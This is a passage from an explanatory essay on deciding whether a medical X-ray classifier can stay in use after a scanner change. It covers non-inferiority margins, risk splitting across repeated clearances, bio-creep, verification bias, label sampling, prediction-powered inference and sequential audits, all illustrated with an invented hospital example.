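In the example, the margin is 3 + 0 − 5 = −2, so the estimated accuracy has to be at least 2 points higher on the new scanner than on the old one. It is 1 point lower, so it does not pass the filter.

The sign of the calibration error is easy to get wrong, because the paper's formal definition amounts to true minus estimated accuracy, while its later formulas use estimated minus true. Putting the error from the definition into the margin formula gives 3 + 5 = 8 points instead of −2, and the filter would then accept larger losses than it would without the correction.

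The correction also requires labels, because it uses the true accuracy on the target data. Pouget and colleagues suggest that the model's owner regularly collect a small labeled sample from a potential user. They did not apply the correction in their experiments because such a sample may be unavailable or unrepresentative. The formula also treats Δ as exact, but with 200 labels and a true accuracy of 86%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 2.5 points, nearly as large as the hospital's margin.

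Pouget and colleagues exclude safety-critical uses and state two other limits. The filter is designed for covariate shift but not for label shift, such as a change in how common the disease is. They also assume that providers and users supply representative data and don't try to get around the filter, which is a strong assumption when both gain from keeping the device.

### Choosing the margin

Drug regulators have long had to set margins that depend on something a trial doesn't measure. In a non-inferiority trial without a placebo group, researchers can't observe how much the established drug helped. FDA calls the established drug's entire effect over placebo M1. A new drug that is worse than the established drug by less than M1 still has some effect. But researchers have to estimate M1 from past trials and assume that the established drug works as well in the new trial as it did then.

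Statisticians call this the constancy assumption. It fails if, for example, bacteria have become resistant to the old drug. FDA describes a trial that rules out a difference of 10 when the old drug's true effect in that trial was smaller than 10, so the new drug seems effective although it might do nothing. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of an ICH guideline, also accepts non-inferiority as evidence that a drug works only if the trial could have distinguished effective treatments from ineffective ones.

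Researchers discount M1 because they can't test constancy inside the trial. Suppose past trials found that the old drug saves 10 lives per 100 patients, with a confidence interval from 6 to 14. A cautious researcher starts from 6 and might reduce it to 5 in case the effect has shrunk since. Doctors then decide how much of that benefit the new drug must preserve. If they choose half, the margin is 2.5 lives per 100 patients, which FDA calls M2. M2 therefore reflects both uncertainty about the old drug's effect and a clinical judgment about how much of it to preserve.

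Statisticians disagree about the second step. In comments on FDA's draft, EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, accepted that weak evidence for constancy may justify discounting M1. It argued that meeting M1 shows that a drug works, and that M2 adds a subjective demand to the question of whether it does. EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, says the margin must fit the clinical context and no rule can cover every situation.

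The idea behind M1 applies well to the hospital. If nobody else looks for the disease on these images, the equivalent of a placebo is a program that flags no one. That program has an error rate of 10% and the classifier has one of 8%, so the device lowers total error by 2 points. The 12% threshold allows a loss of 4 points, twice the device's whole effect. By the logic of a drug trial, meeting that threshold would not show that the device does anything useful.

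A measure that gives misses more weight gives a more sensible margin. If one miss counts as ten false alarms, the harm-weighted error is 1.00 without the device and 0.17 with it on the old scanner, a reduction of 0.83. If doctors want to keep at least 80% of that reduction, the threshold is 0.17 + 0.2 × 0.83, or about 0.34. Of the invented changes to the scanner, the one that only added false alarms (0.21) would pass, and the two that made the device miss more sick patients (0.47 and 0.53) would fail. If a radiologist would read the images anyway, the hospital has to compare the device with the radiologist rather than with no device.

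### Discounting for an assumption nobody can test

The discount is harder to transfer from drug trials. In a drug trial, researchers observe outcomes for both drugs, and only the comparison with placebo depends on constancy. They can also base the discount on how much the old drug's effect varied between past trials. The hospital has no outcomes from the new scanner and probably no record of earlier scanner changes.

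The hospital could still write a discount into its rule by multiplying the critic's discrepancy by a factor above 1. With a factor of 1.5, the bound becomes

0.08 + 1.5 × 0.02 + 0.019 = 0.129

and the device no longer passes. In fact, any factor above about 1.03 reverses the decision. The 11.9% passes only if the hospital trusts the critic almost completely.

Someone has to justify the factor, and the manufacturer is in the best position to do it. It could collect results from hospitals that changed scanners and later obtained labels, then divide the true discrepancy by the discrepancy the critic found in each case. If the ratio never exceeded 1.4 in several dozen scanner changes, a factor of 1.5 would have some basis. Without such a record the factor is a guess, but writing down a guess in advance is still better than implicitly using a factor of exactly 1.

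No reasonable factor protects against an assumption the hospital knows is false. Under the revised disease definition, the true discrepancy was 5 points, 2.5 times the discrepancy the critic found. A hospital that knows of such a change should stop using the rule, just as researchers would not run a non-inferiority trial against an antibiotic that has stopped working.

Drug trials also use a stricter significance level. FDA describes the usual test as one-sided at 2.5%, half the risk the hospital chose. At that level, the hospital's bound is 0.121, just over the threshold even without a discount.

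In a badly run trial, patients skip doses and doctors record outcomes loosely, which makes the two drugs look more alike and a non-inferiority result easier to get. A badly trained critic similarly makes a low error bound easier to get. The rule therefore has to set a minimum quality for the critic, for example by using the validity score that Rosenfeld and Garg proposed.

### Twelve clearances in a year

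So far the hospital has had one alarm. A monitor that compares large batches of images every month could easily raise 12 in a year, and each clearance carries its own risk of a bound below the true error. If each risk is 5% and the clearances are independent, the chance that at least one bound fails is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

The usual remedy is to split the yearly 5% risk evenly over the 12 planned clearances, which gives each one 0.05 / 12, or about 0.4%. The total yearly risk then stays within 5% whether or not the clearances are independent. The table shows how this changes the X-ray bound with 20,000 images on each side.

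| Clearances in the year | Chance of at least one failed bound at 5% each | Risk per clearance after splitting | Bound | 12% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 0.119 | passes |
| 4 | 19% | 1.25% | 0.123 | not shown |
| 12 | 46% | 0.42% | 0.126 | not shown |
| 52 | 93% | 0.10% | 0.129 | not shown |

Splitting the risk across several clearances raises the bound only slightly, because the risk enters Rosenfeld and Garg's formula through a logarithm. Going from one clearance to 52 adds about one percentage point. But the hospital had less than a tenth of a point to spare, so planning even four clearances reverses its decision. To pass with 12, it would need about 34,300 source images and as many target images, instead of 20,000 of each. Adding only unlabeled target images wouldn't be enough, since with 20,000 source images the bound stays above 0.123 however many target images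 there are.

The clearances aren't independent, because the hospital measures the source error on the same labeled images every time. If those images are unusually easy, all 12 bounds are too low. This dependence makes the chance of at least one failure lower than 46%, but failures tend to come in groups.

Splitting the risk doesn't protect against false assumptions, and the assumption about the critic has to hold for each shift separately. If staff think it holds 90% of the time, and the shifts are unrelated, the chance that it holds for all 12 is 0.9¹², or about 28%. After a year of clearances, the hospital should worry more about a false assumption than about sampling error.

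For continuous monitoring, Pouget and colleagues propose a looser remedy, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It limits the expected share of wrong verdicts among all the SUITABLE ones, rather than the chance of any wrong verdict. At 5%, a hospital would accept that about one clearance in 20 might be wrong. The procedure also requires ranking all the p-values before reaching any verdict, but the hospital has to act on each alarm before it knows about the next.

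A hospital whose bound is 0.123 in the first week may wait for more images and recompute the bound for the same alarm only if it planned the number of attempts and divided the risk among them. Pouget and colleagues mention two established methods for repeated testing as data accumulate. The Pocock method is equally strict every time, while the O'Brien-Fleming method is very strict at first and relaxes later.

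### Bio-creep

Repeated comparisons can also cause harm without any statistical mistake. Suppose the hospital accepts a rise in error of at most 4 points, and a small change in scanners, patients or software adds 2 points each year. For simplicity, both rules in the table use the true error.

| Year | True error | Rise since last year | Rise since the source test | Rule that compares with last year | Rule that compares with the source test |
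|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2 points | 2 points | accept | accept |
| 2 | 12% | 2 | 4 | accept | accept |
| 3 | 14% | 2 | 6 | accept | refuse |
| 6 | 20% | 2 | 12 | accept | refuse |

After six years the error has more than doubled, even though every step passed the rule that compares it with the year before. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Each new drug is slightly worse than the one before but within the margin, and then becomes the comparison for the next.

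Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the problem for software updates. A manufacturer keeps proposing new versions of a classifier. A version passes if a test shows that its sensitivity and specificity are each less than 5 points worse than those of the comparison version, and that at least one of them is better. In one simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Each step looked like an acceptable trade, but performance declined steadily over the sequence.

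When the researchers compared each proposal with the last approved version, sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9% over 200 rounds. Both measures fell about 7 points in total, although no single step was allowed to lose more than 5 points. When they compared each proposal with the original version, both measures stayed near 78%.

In the hospital the classifier never changes, but the same thing can happen through the reference data. After clearing the new scanner, staff will want to update the monitor with the new images, because otherwise it would raise the same alarm every month. It would be a mistake to treat those images as source data with an error of 8%, because their error is unknown and the hospital has only the bound of 11.9%. If the next calculation starts from that bound, with the same discrepancy and sampling term, the result is about 16%, so a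 correctly computed chain of label-free bounds fails the acceptance rule at the second step. The hospital can update the monitor, but it should compute every bound from the original labeled images.

A fixed reference becomes too lenient if the device improves. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the proposed versions got better for 15 rounds and then alternately worse and better. The policy that always compared them with the weak first version approved 43 on average, because nearly any version was good enough, and final sensitivity was 74.9%. Comparing with the last approved version gave 80.1%. They also tested a policy that requires a new version to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version. It did well in both simulations, with a final sensitivity of 77.8% in the first and 79.9% in the second.

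The hospital should change the reference only when labels show that the classifier has become more accurate, perhaps after an approved update. The better result can then become the new reference. A label-free clearance should never change it.

Feng and colleagues limit the number of bad approvals with a risk budget. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again after a set period. Without this renewal, the budget runs out and the policy can approve almost nothing. A hospital that allows itself a 5% risk per year uses the same idea and should say so openly, because the risk over ten years is much larger than 5%.

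According to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), these methods control errors over time only if the data always come from the same distribution. A shift alarm means that this is no longer true. Feng and colleagues simulated the problem by letting the ranking of the versions change over time. Bad versions then passed because they looked good at certain moments, and the strict policy ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% if the first version had been kept. All their simulations used labeled monitoring data, which the hospital does not have. They suggest that experts might do a full analysis every couple of years and leave only the decisions in between to an automatic rule.

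### What to fix before the first alarm

FDA requires drug researchers to specify the margin before the trial. A hospital has at least as much reason to set its threshold in advance, because it can compute a bound in an afternoon and immediately see which thresholds the device would pass. The table lists the choices a written rule should settle, with example values for the invented hospital in the middle column.

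| Choice | Example | What can happen if it stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Measure and threshold | Total error at most 12%, with a separate limit on missed disease | After a bound of 12.6%, someone raises the limit to 13% |
| Reference data | The 20,000 labeled images from the old scanner | Each cleared shift becomes the new normal |
| Method | Critic on the classifier's outputs, highest of ten bounds from different random starts, minimum validity score of 0.95 | Staff try several versions and report the lowest |
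| Risk | 5% per year, split over 12 clearances | Every clearance uses the full 5% |
| Sample | All images from the first eight weeks, one per patient, one calculation | Staff add images until the device passes |
| Discount | Critic's discrepancy times 1.5 | Staff choose a factor that keeps the device in use |
| Exclusions | New disease definition, new patient group, network trained to hide shifts | The rule clears a device when its assumption is known to be false |
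| Consequence of "not shown" | A radiologist reads every image that the classifier passed as normal | The device continues as before |
| Expiry | Clearance ends after six months or at the next known event | A temporary permission becomes permanent |

The hospital should date the document and give a copy to somebody who doesn't benefit from keeping the device, such as an outside reviewer. It can improve the rule later, but changes should apply only to future alarms. It should also record every bound anyone computes, including those that fail.

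Under this full rule, the discount and the split risk raise the hospital's bound from 11.9% to 13.6% (0.08 + 0.03 + 0.026), and the result is "not shown". Larger samples could change that, but the hospital would need about 137,000 images on each side, with labels for all those from the old scanner.

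## When labels must be collected, and which cases to label

The hospital's full rule gave the result "not shown". A few hundred labels from the new scanner would answer the question more directly than additional images from the old one. They would also reveal whether the disease definition had been revised or an early sign had been lost.

### When a passing bound is not enough

Some situations call for labels even if the bound is below the threshold.

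| Situation | Why the bound doesn't settle it | Labels that would |
|---|---|---|
| The disease definition or the share of sick patients may have changed | The assumption about the critic may be false, and the same flags can fit different error rates | A random sample, labeled under the current definition |
| The new images resemble no old ones | The old labels give no direct evidence about them | A random sample of the new-looking images |
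| Missed disease is the main danger | A bound on total error barely limits misses when few patients are sick | A sample that includes unflagged images |
| The bound is within a point or so of the threshold | A slightly larger true discrepancy reverses the decision | A few hundred random cases |
| The device clears patients without a human reader | The acceptable chance of harm is lower than the bound can deliver | Unflagged images, before the device works alone again |
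| Alarms keep coming | Every clearance is another chance that the assumption is false | A random sample every month |

Shifts that are neither pure label shift nor pure covariate shift are common in medicine. Podkopaev and Ramdas give the example of a flu season or an epidemic, when the share of sick patients may change and mutations or partly effective vaccines may also change their symptoms.

In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) write that label-free estimates of performance give up the statistical guarantees regulators require, and that label-free detectors can't measure how much a device has deteriorated. The first criticism fits estimates such as average thresholded confidence better than it fits the disagreement bound, which has a guarantee. But that guarantee depends on an assumption that is doubtful or insufficient in these six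 situations.

### The case for relying on a bound for a limited time

Sometimes the hospital can't get labels soon. Outcomes in breast screening can take more than three years, and a biopsy can injure a healthy person. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a guide to sources of bias, says that giving every patient the same gold-standard test may be clinically or ethically inappropriate. If the only choices are to suspend the device or to continue, a passing bound is better than no evidence.

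By the earlier figures, a device that replaces one of two human readers would help find 100 more of the next 2,000 sick patients if the shift is benign and miss 500 more if it is harmful. If the 13% chance of harm applied to missed disease as well as to total error, continuing to use the device would find 0.87 × 100 − 0.13 × 500, or 22, more sick patients on average. For a device that works alone, this calculation gives about 43 fewer. The same bound could therefore justify a few months of use in the first role but none in the second.

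The average gain is 22, but the possible loss is 500 and grows with every patient. The bound should therefore justify continued use only until labels arrive, a period that never ends if nobody has ordered them.

Some labels can still be collected when the reference standard is slow or invasive, so this case is also narrower than it seems. Two radiologists can reread a random sample of X-rays within weeks, and only patients with a suspicious finding need a CT scan. These labels are less reliable than biopsies of every patient, but they would reveal many of the failures that the bound can't detect.

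### What the labels cost

Suppose the hospital wants to show that the error on the new scanner is below a limit p₀, and expects the true error to be p₁. It accepts a 5% risk of a false clearance at the limit and wants an 80% chance of success if p₁ is right. The usual normal approximation for the number of random labels is

n = [ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

With p₀ = 0.12 and p₁ = 0.08, the numerator is 0.763, the denominator is 0.04 and n is 364. The device passes if it gets 33 or fewer of the 364 images wrong. For sensitivity, the same formula gives the number of sick patients needed, and dividing that by the prevalence gives the number of randomly chosen images the hospital has to label.

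| To show | If the true value is | Cases that count | Random images, 10% prevalence | Random images, 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total error below 12% | 8% | 364 images | 364 | 364 |
| Total error below 12% | 10% | 1,549 images | 1,549 | 1,549 |
| Total error below 12% | 11% | 6,366 images | 6,366 | 6,366 |
| Sensitivity above 85% | 90% | 283 sick patients | 2,830 | 28,300 |
| Sensitivity above 85% | 88% | 824 sick patients | 8,240 | 82,400 |

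At an assumed three minutes per reading, one radiologist would need about 18 hours to produce 364 labels, 140 hours for 2,830, and 1,400 hours for 28,300. The hospital also has only 20,000 images, too few for 28,300 labels. A random audit of total error is feasible for almost any hospital, but an audit of sensitivity for a rare disease may not be.

Published studies divide by prevalence in the same way. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* tested software that looks for 16 findings on CT scans, and needed 59 cases with disease to estimate a sensitivity of about 81% to within 10 points. At an average prevalence of 25%, that meant 236 scans. A 10-point margin would be too wide for the X-ray hospital, which has to distinguish 90% from 85%.

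A hospital that runs many devices needs labels for each one. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that a team at the Mayo Clinic has released 17 algorithms into radiology practice since 2019. Auditing total error once for each algorithm, at 364 labels per audit, would take about 6,200 labels, and auditing sensitivity once for each at 10% prevalence would take about 48,000. According to a review that Dolin and colleagues cite, only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with FDA included a plan for surveillance after deployment.

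### Why flagged cases alone hide missed disease

Flagged patients get a CT scan or a biopsy anyway, so the hospital can use their diagnoses as labels at no extra cost. It may be tempted to judge the device by these labels.

Suppose the new scanner lowers every patient's score. The classifier now finds 1,000 of the 2,000 sick patients and wrongly flags 594 healthy ones. Of the flagged patients, 63% are sick, up from 56% on the old scanner. A hospital that labels only the flagged patients would conclude that the device had improved, although it misses 800 more sick patients than before. If it calculated sensitivity from these labels, it would get 100%, because none of the missed patients are in the data.

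Statisticians call this partial verification bias. It occurs whenever a positive result makes a patient more likely to get the definitive test. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose result is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so they learn little about cancer in men below it. The same problem affects AI for thyroid nodules. Surgeons generally send tissue to a laboratory only from nodules they remove. The reported performance of AI models trained and tested on such patients is therefore probably too optimistic, according to *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*.

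In practice, some unflagged patients also get a diagnosis. The next table uses the invented case in which the scanner hides faint signs of disease, so true sensitivity is 60% and true specificity is 92%. The hospital has labels for all flagged patients and for a random 5% of the others.

| | Sick | Healthy | Sick, with label | Healthy, with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 1,404 | 1,200 | 1,404 |
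| Not flagged | 800 | 16,596 | 40 | 830 |

Calculated from the labeled patients alone, sensitivity is 1,200 / 1,240 = 97%, which is much too high, and specificity is 830 / 2,234 = 37%, which is much too low. Counting each labeled patient in the second row 20 times corrects both estimates, because each stands for 20 unflagged patients. That gives 800 missed patients and about 16,600 correctly cleared ones, so sensitivity returns to 60% and specificity to 92%. The biostatisticians Begg and Greenes published a correction of this kind in 1983.

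*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) measured this bias in programs that search electronic health records for patients with a given condition. Over 162 scenarios, the uncorrected calculation overstated sensitivity by 12.9 percentage points and understated specificity by 38.1. When the researchers checked a random sample of the patients the program had not flagged and weighted the results, the bias in sensitivity fell to about half a percentage point. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time, but the interval for sensitivity was about 22 points wide on average. An adaptive design, which could change the sampling after a pilot, was hardly better than random sampling.

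The correction also becomes unreliable when the sample contains few missed patients. If the classifier still had a sensitivity of 90% and the hospital labeled 1% of the unflagged patients, it would label 168 people and expect to find two missed patients. It would have a 14% chance of finding none and estimating the sensitivity at 100%, and about the same chance of finding four or more and estimating it at 82% or less. The simulation study with the prostate example found such corrections inadequate when there are few false negatives.

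### Why a lottery should choose the patients

The factor of 20 is right only if the 5% are a random sample of the unflagged patients. The tutorial *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) treats the unlabeled patients as missing data and describes corrections that work if a patient's chance of getting a label depends only on the test result and other recorded facts. Doctors violate this condition when they order a CT scan because a patient looks ill or coughs up blood, since the X-ray software receives none of this information.

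*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes the effect in software that predicts blocked heart arteries from electrocardiograms. Doctors test some patients because of information that isn't in the electrocardiogram. A normal-looking recording can then be associated with a higher risk among tested patients, but not among untested patients.

In the X-ray hospital, this bias could make a good device look much worse than it is. Suppose the classifier misses 200 of 2,000 sick patients, as it did on the old scanner, and doctors send 5% of the unflagged patients for a CT scan. Because they choose patients with symptoms, they find 100 of the 200. Multiplying by 20 gives an estimate of 2,000 missed patients and a sensitivity of 47%, when the true sensitivity is 90%.

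The hospital can prevent both errors by having a computer draw the sample at random. It should then try to get a label for every patient in the sample, including those who look healthy. Waiting for reports of harm isn't a substitute, because hospitals report few adverse events involving medical devices, as *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes.

### Labeling some groups more often than others

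In a random sample, most labels go to healthy people with low scores. The hospital can instead label more images from groups that are likely to contain errors, as long as it knows each image's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. This method is called enrichment with importance weights. In the next example, the hospital labels 200 images from each of three groups.

| Group | Images | Labels | Weight of each label | Sick in the sample | Estimated sick in the group |
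|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,200 | 200 | 16 | 112 | 1,792 |
| Not flagged, score just below the cut-off | 1,800 | 200 | 9 | 20 | 180 |
| Not flagged, low score | 15,000 | 200 | 75 | 1 | 75 |

The device missed an estimated 180 + 75 = 255 of 2,047 patients with the disease, so its estimated sensitivity is about 88%. The 88 healthy patients among the flagged patients who were labeled represent 1,408 false alarms, so the estimated total error is (1,408 + 255) / 20,000, or 8.3%. Without the weights, the hospital would have counted 109 errors in 600 labels, or 18%, and withdrawn a device that works.

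The precision of the sensitivity estimate depends mainly on the third group, the patients with low scores. If the sample had contained no sick patients from this group, the estimate would have been 91%. With two, it would have been 84%, below the 85% limit. The 600 labels therefore estimate sensitivity only about as precisely as 800 random labels would. Moving labels from the flagged group to the low-score group helps. If the 600 labels were split 60, 150 and 390 across the three groups, they would be about as precise as 1,030 random ones.

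The gain from enrichment is modest because it relies on the classifier's scores to predict where the errors are. A scanner that hides faint signs of disease moves sick patients into the low-score group, where each label has the largest weight. Enrichment helps most when the classifier is still uncertain about the patients it gets wrong.

### Labeling the most unusual images

To check for harm, Rabanser and colleagues instead ranked the new images by how confidently a domain classifier assigned them to the target data, then labeled the top-ranked ones. They call the method a heuristic.

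Labelling only the most unusual images can stress-test the classifier, but it can't estimate the overall error rate. Suppose the hospital labels the 100 most unusual of 20,000 images and the classifier gets 25 wrong. If the error rate on the other 19,900 is still 8%, the overall rate is 8.1% and the device is well within its limit. But those 100 labels alone are compatible with almost any overall rate, because the other images had no chance of being selected, and weighting can't correct for that.

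A good result is just as easy to misread. The top of the list might contain images with a new text marker in the corner, which the classifier handles correctly. The 1,200 shadows missed under the revised disease definition look the same as before, so they would not be expected to appear near the top. The hospital can use the list to learn how the scanner changed its images, and perhaps to find a failure quickly, but it should base the decision on a separate random sample.

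Dolin and colleagues describe a related approach from active learning, which is to label the cases the model is most uncertain about. This has the same weakness if the hospital always labels only the most uncertain cases, but it can give a valid estimate of the error if every image has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Prediction-powered inference uses the unlabeled images without trusting them. The hospital needs a program that predicts, for each image, the probability that the classifier is wrong. It then calculates

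estimated error = average predicted error on all images + average of (actual error − predicted error) on the labeled images

Suppose the program predicts an average error of 7.0% on all 20,000 images. On 400 randomly chosen images with labels, it predicted 7.2%, but the classifier was wrong on 9.5%. Adding the difference as a correction gives an estimate of 7.0 + (9.5 − 7.2) = 9.3%. If the program's predictions are always 5 points too low, the correction adds those 5 points back, so the estimate is right on average, however poor the program is.

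If the hospital has plenty of unlabeled images and gives the predictions the best weight, the number of labels it needs falls by the share of the variation in errors that the program explains. Amoukou and colleagues' error predictor explained less than 30% of that variation in most of their tests. At 30%, the hospital would need about 255 labels instead of 364.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* tested the idea on small photographs with gradually increasing noise. At each step, the monitor received one labeled image and 15 unlabeled ones. The classifier's average error passed the limit at step 600. A monitor that used only labeled images raised an alarm at about step 800, one that used both kinds did so at about step 760, and one that used no labels never did. Adding the unlabeled images therefore shortened the delay by a fifth,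 but the monitor needed only 5% fewer labels. In a test with a language model that answered questions, the alarm came at about step 450 with the best predictor and step 509 with the weakest. The researchers generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a hospital that wanted 5% would have to wait longer for a real one.

Active inference also selects which images to label, giving each a chance of selection in proportion to how uncertain its prediction is. The correction for a labeled image, which is its actual error minus its predicted error, is divided by that chance. This keeps the error count correct on average. For example, suppose the classifier is wrong on an image with a predicted error of 50% and a 5% chance of selection. The image contributes 0.5 + 0.5/0.05 = 10.5 errors if it is labeled and 0.5 if it is not. The average is 0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct because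 the classifier made one error.

If the predicted error is 2%, the chance of selection falls to 1.4%. If such an image is selected and the device got it wrong, it counts as 0.02 + 0.98/0.014, or about 70 errors. The estimate is still right on average, but a few confident mistakes can make it vary widely. The hospital should therefore give every image a minimum chance of selection, which the theory behind the method also requires.

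Brawand and colleagues extended active inference to several prediction programs with different costs and accuracies. Their method picks the best program or combination for each case and then decides whether to pay for a label. They tested it on three monitoring tasks and compared it with active inference that used a single program:

- For AI-written summaries of laboratory results, the confidence interval for the share of consistent summaries was about 10% narrower.
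- For the share of patients with an underactive thyroid, it was up to 40% narrower on the smallest budget and about 20% narrower on the largest.
- For claims in AI-written and human-written hospital records, the gain was about 15% on the smallest budgets and disappeared on large ones.

A method that makes the interval 10% narrower can reach the original width with roughly a fifth fewer labels. None of the three tasks involved errors on medical images, so the hospital can't assume the same gain. The method also needs some labeled cases at the start to learn where the predictions are uncertain, and Brawand and colleagues warn that a later shift makes what it learned out of date. Since the hospital still knows each image's chance of selection, this would mainly widen the interval. Brawand and colleagues also warn that poor uncertainty estimates can lead to too few labels for some groups of patients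 and hide a decline in performance for those groups.

### Stopping an audit early

The hospital can stop before labeling all 364 images if the first ones give a clear answer, but it then needs a test that allows for repeated checks.

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, does this for a yes-or-no outcome. To distinguish an 8% error rate from a 12% one, the hospital keeps a running total that starts at zero. Each correct answer adds ln(0.92/0.88) = 0.044, and each mistake subtracts ln(0.12/0.08) = 0.405. The hospital clears the device when the total reaches ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77 and stops with "not shown" when it falls to ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.56.

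The device could pass after 63 labels if it made no mistakes, and each mistake would add about ten labels to that minimum. After 100 labels, the hospital would clear the device if it had made at most 3 mistakes, stop using it if it had made 14 or more, and otherwise continue the audit. The audit takes about 225 labels on average if the true error is 8% and about 140 if it is 12%. By chance, an audit can take more than 364 labels, so the hospital should also set a maximum and treat the result as "not shown" if the audit reaches it without a decision.

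Podkopaev and Ramdas's confidence sequences are more flexible because the hospital doesn't have to specify an expected error such as 8%. They also work when labels arrive in delayed batches. The published detector raises alarms, but a hospital can use the same kind of sequence to put an upper limit on the error when deciding whether to keep the device in use.

Neither method corrects for labels that arrive in a misleading order. In Kelly and colleagues' data, the system looked much more sensitive when judged on the cancers that screening found at once than on the full follow-up. The hospital should draw the images in a random order at the start and enter the results in that order, even if it has to wait for a slow result.

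### When the reference standard is wrong

All these calculations treat the label as the truth. Suppose the labels come from radiologists who are wrong 5% of the time, independently of the classifier. A classifier with a true error of 8% then disagrees with the labels on

0.08 × 0.95 + 0.92 × 0.05 = 12.2%

of the images, which is over the limit. Even a perfect device would appear to be wrong 5% of the time.

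Mistakes that the classifier and the radiologist share are more dangerous. If the new scanner smooths away faint signs, a radiologist who reads the same image may not see them either. Suppose the classifier misses 800 of 2,000 sick patients, and the radiologist also misses 600 of those 800. The hospital would count only 200 missed patients and estimate the sensitivity as 1,200 / 1,400 = 86%, when it is actually 60%. More readings of the same images wouldn't help, so at least part of the sample needs a reference standard that doesn't depend on the scanner, such as CT, biopsy or follow-up.

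Using different standards for different patients also introduces bias. In PIOPED, a study of lung scans for blood clots, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans, but only 57 of them received the definitive test, an X-ray of the blood vessels with contrast dye. For the other 74, the researchers relied on follow-up, which showed no evidence of a clot. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better standard for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, says the direction of the bias can vary. The review seems right, because weak follow-up may miss disease, but it may also lead researchers to count an illness that began later as present at the time of the scan.

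The hospital should also check how it labeled the source images. If the labels came from biopsies for the old scanner and from radiologists for the new one, the measured error can change even if the classifier's true error has not. Getting both kinds of label for a few dozen patients would show how much they differ.

### What to do while labels are pending

A second reading protects patients best. If radiologists read every image the classifier left unflagged, they would have to read 16,796 of every 20,000 images, 84% of what they would read without the device. Reading only the 1,800 images just below the cut-off would take 9%, but could miss patients with faint signs, whose scores may be much lower. Lowering the cut-off has a similar effect. On the same images, it can only add flags, so it can't reduce sensitivity, but it increases false alarms.

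Where two people normally read each image, the device can become a third reader instead of replacing one of them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) compared the two arrangements. Two radiologists alone found 105 of the 115 cancers counted in the study. With the software as a third reader, the screening program found all 115 and recalled 838 women. If the software had replaced one radiologist, the program would have recalled 704 women but missed four or five of the cancers. The 115 include only cancers that a person or the software found, so the number that went undetected is unknown. Adding the software as a third reader limits the harm if the software deteriorates, because two radiologists still read every image, but it takes more reading time and leads to more recalls.

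Restricting use is easier if the hospital still has an old imaging machine. It can keep using the device on images from the old machine, where the source test still applies, and run it silently on images from the new one until the labels arrive. Kelly and colleagues recommend introducing AI systems in phases and adjusting the cut-off to local conditions, because a change of machine type roughly doubled the recall rate in their study. But the hospital needs labels to choose a new cut-off well.

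Each of these measures needs an end date. For the X-ray hospital, eight weeks might be enough to draw 364 images, have two radiologists read them and send the doubtful cases for CT. The written permission should name the person who has to deliver the labels and expire on the end date even if the labels are late.
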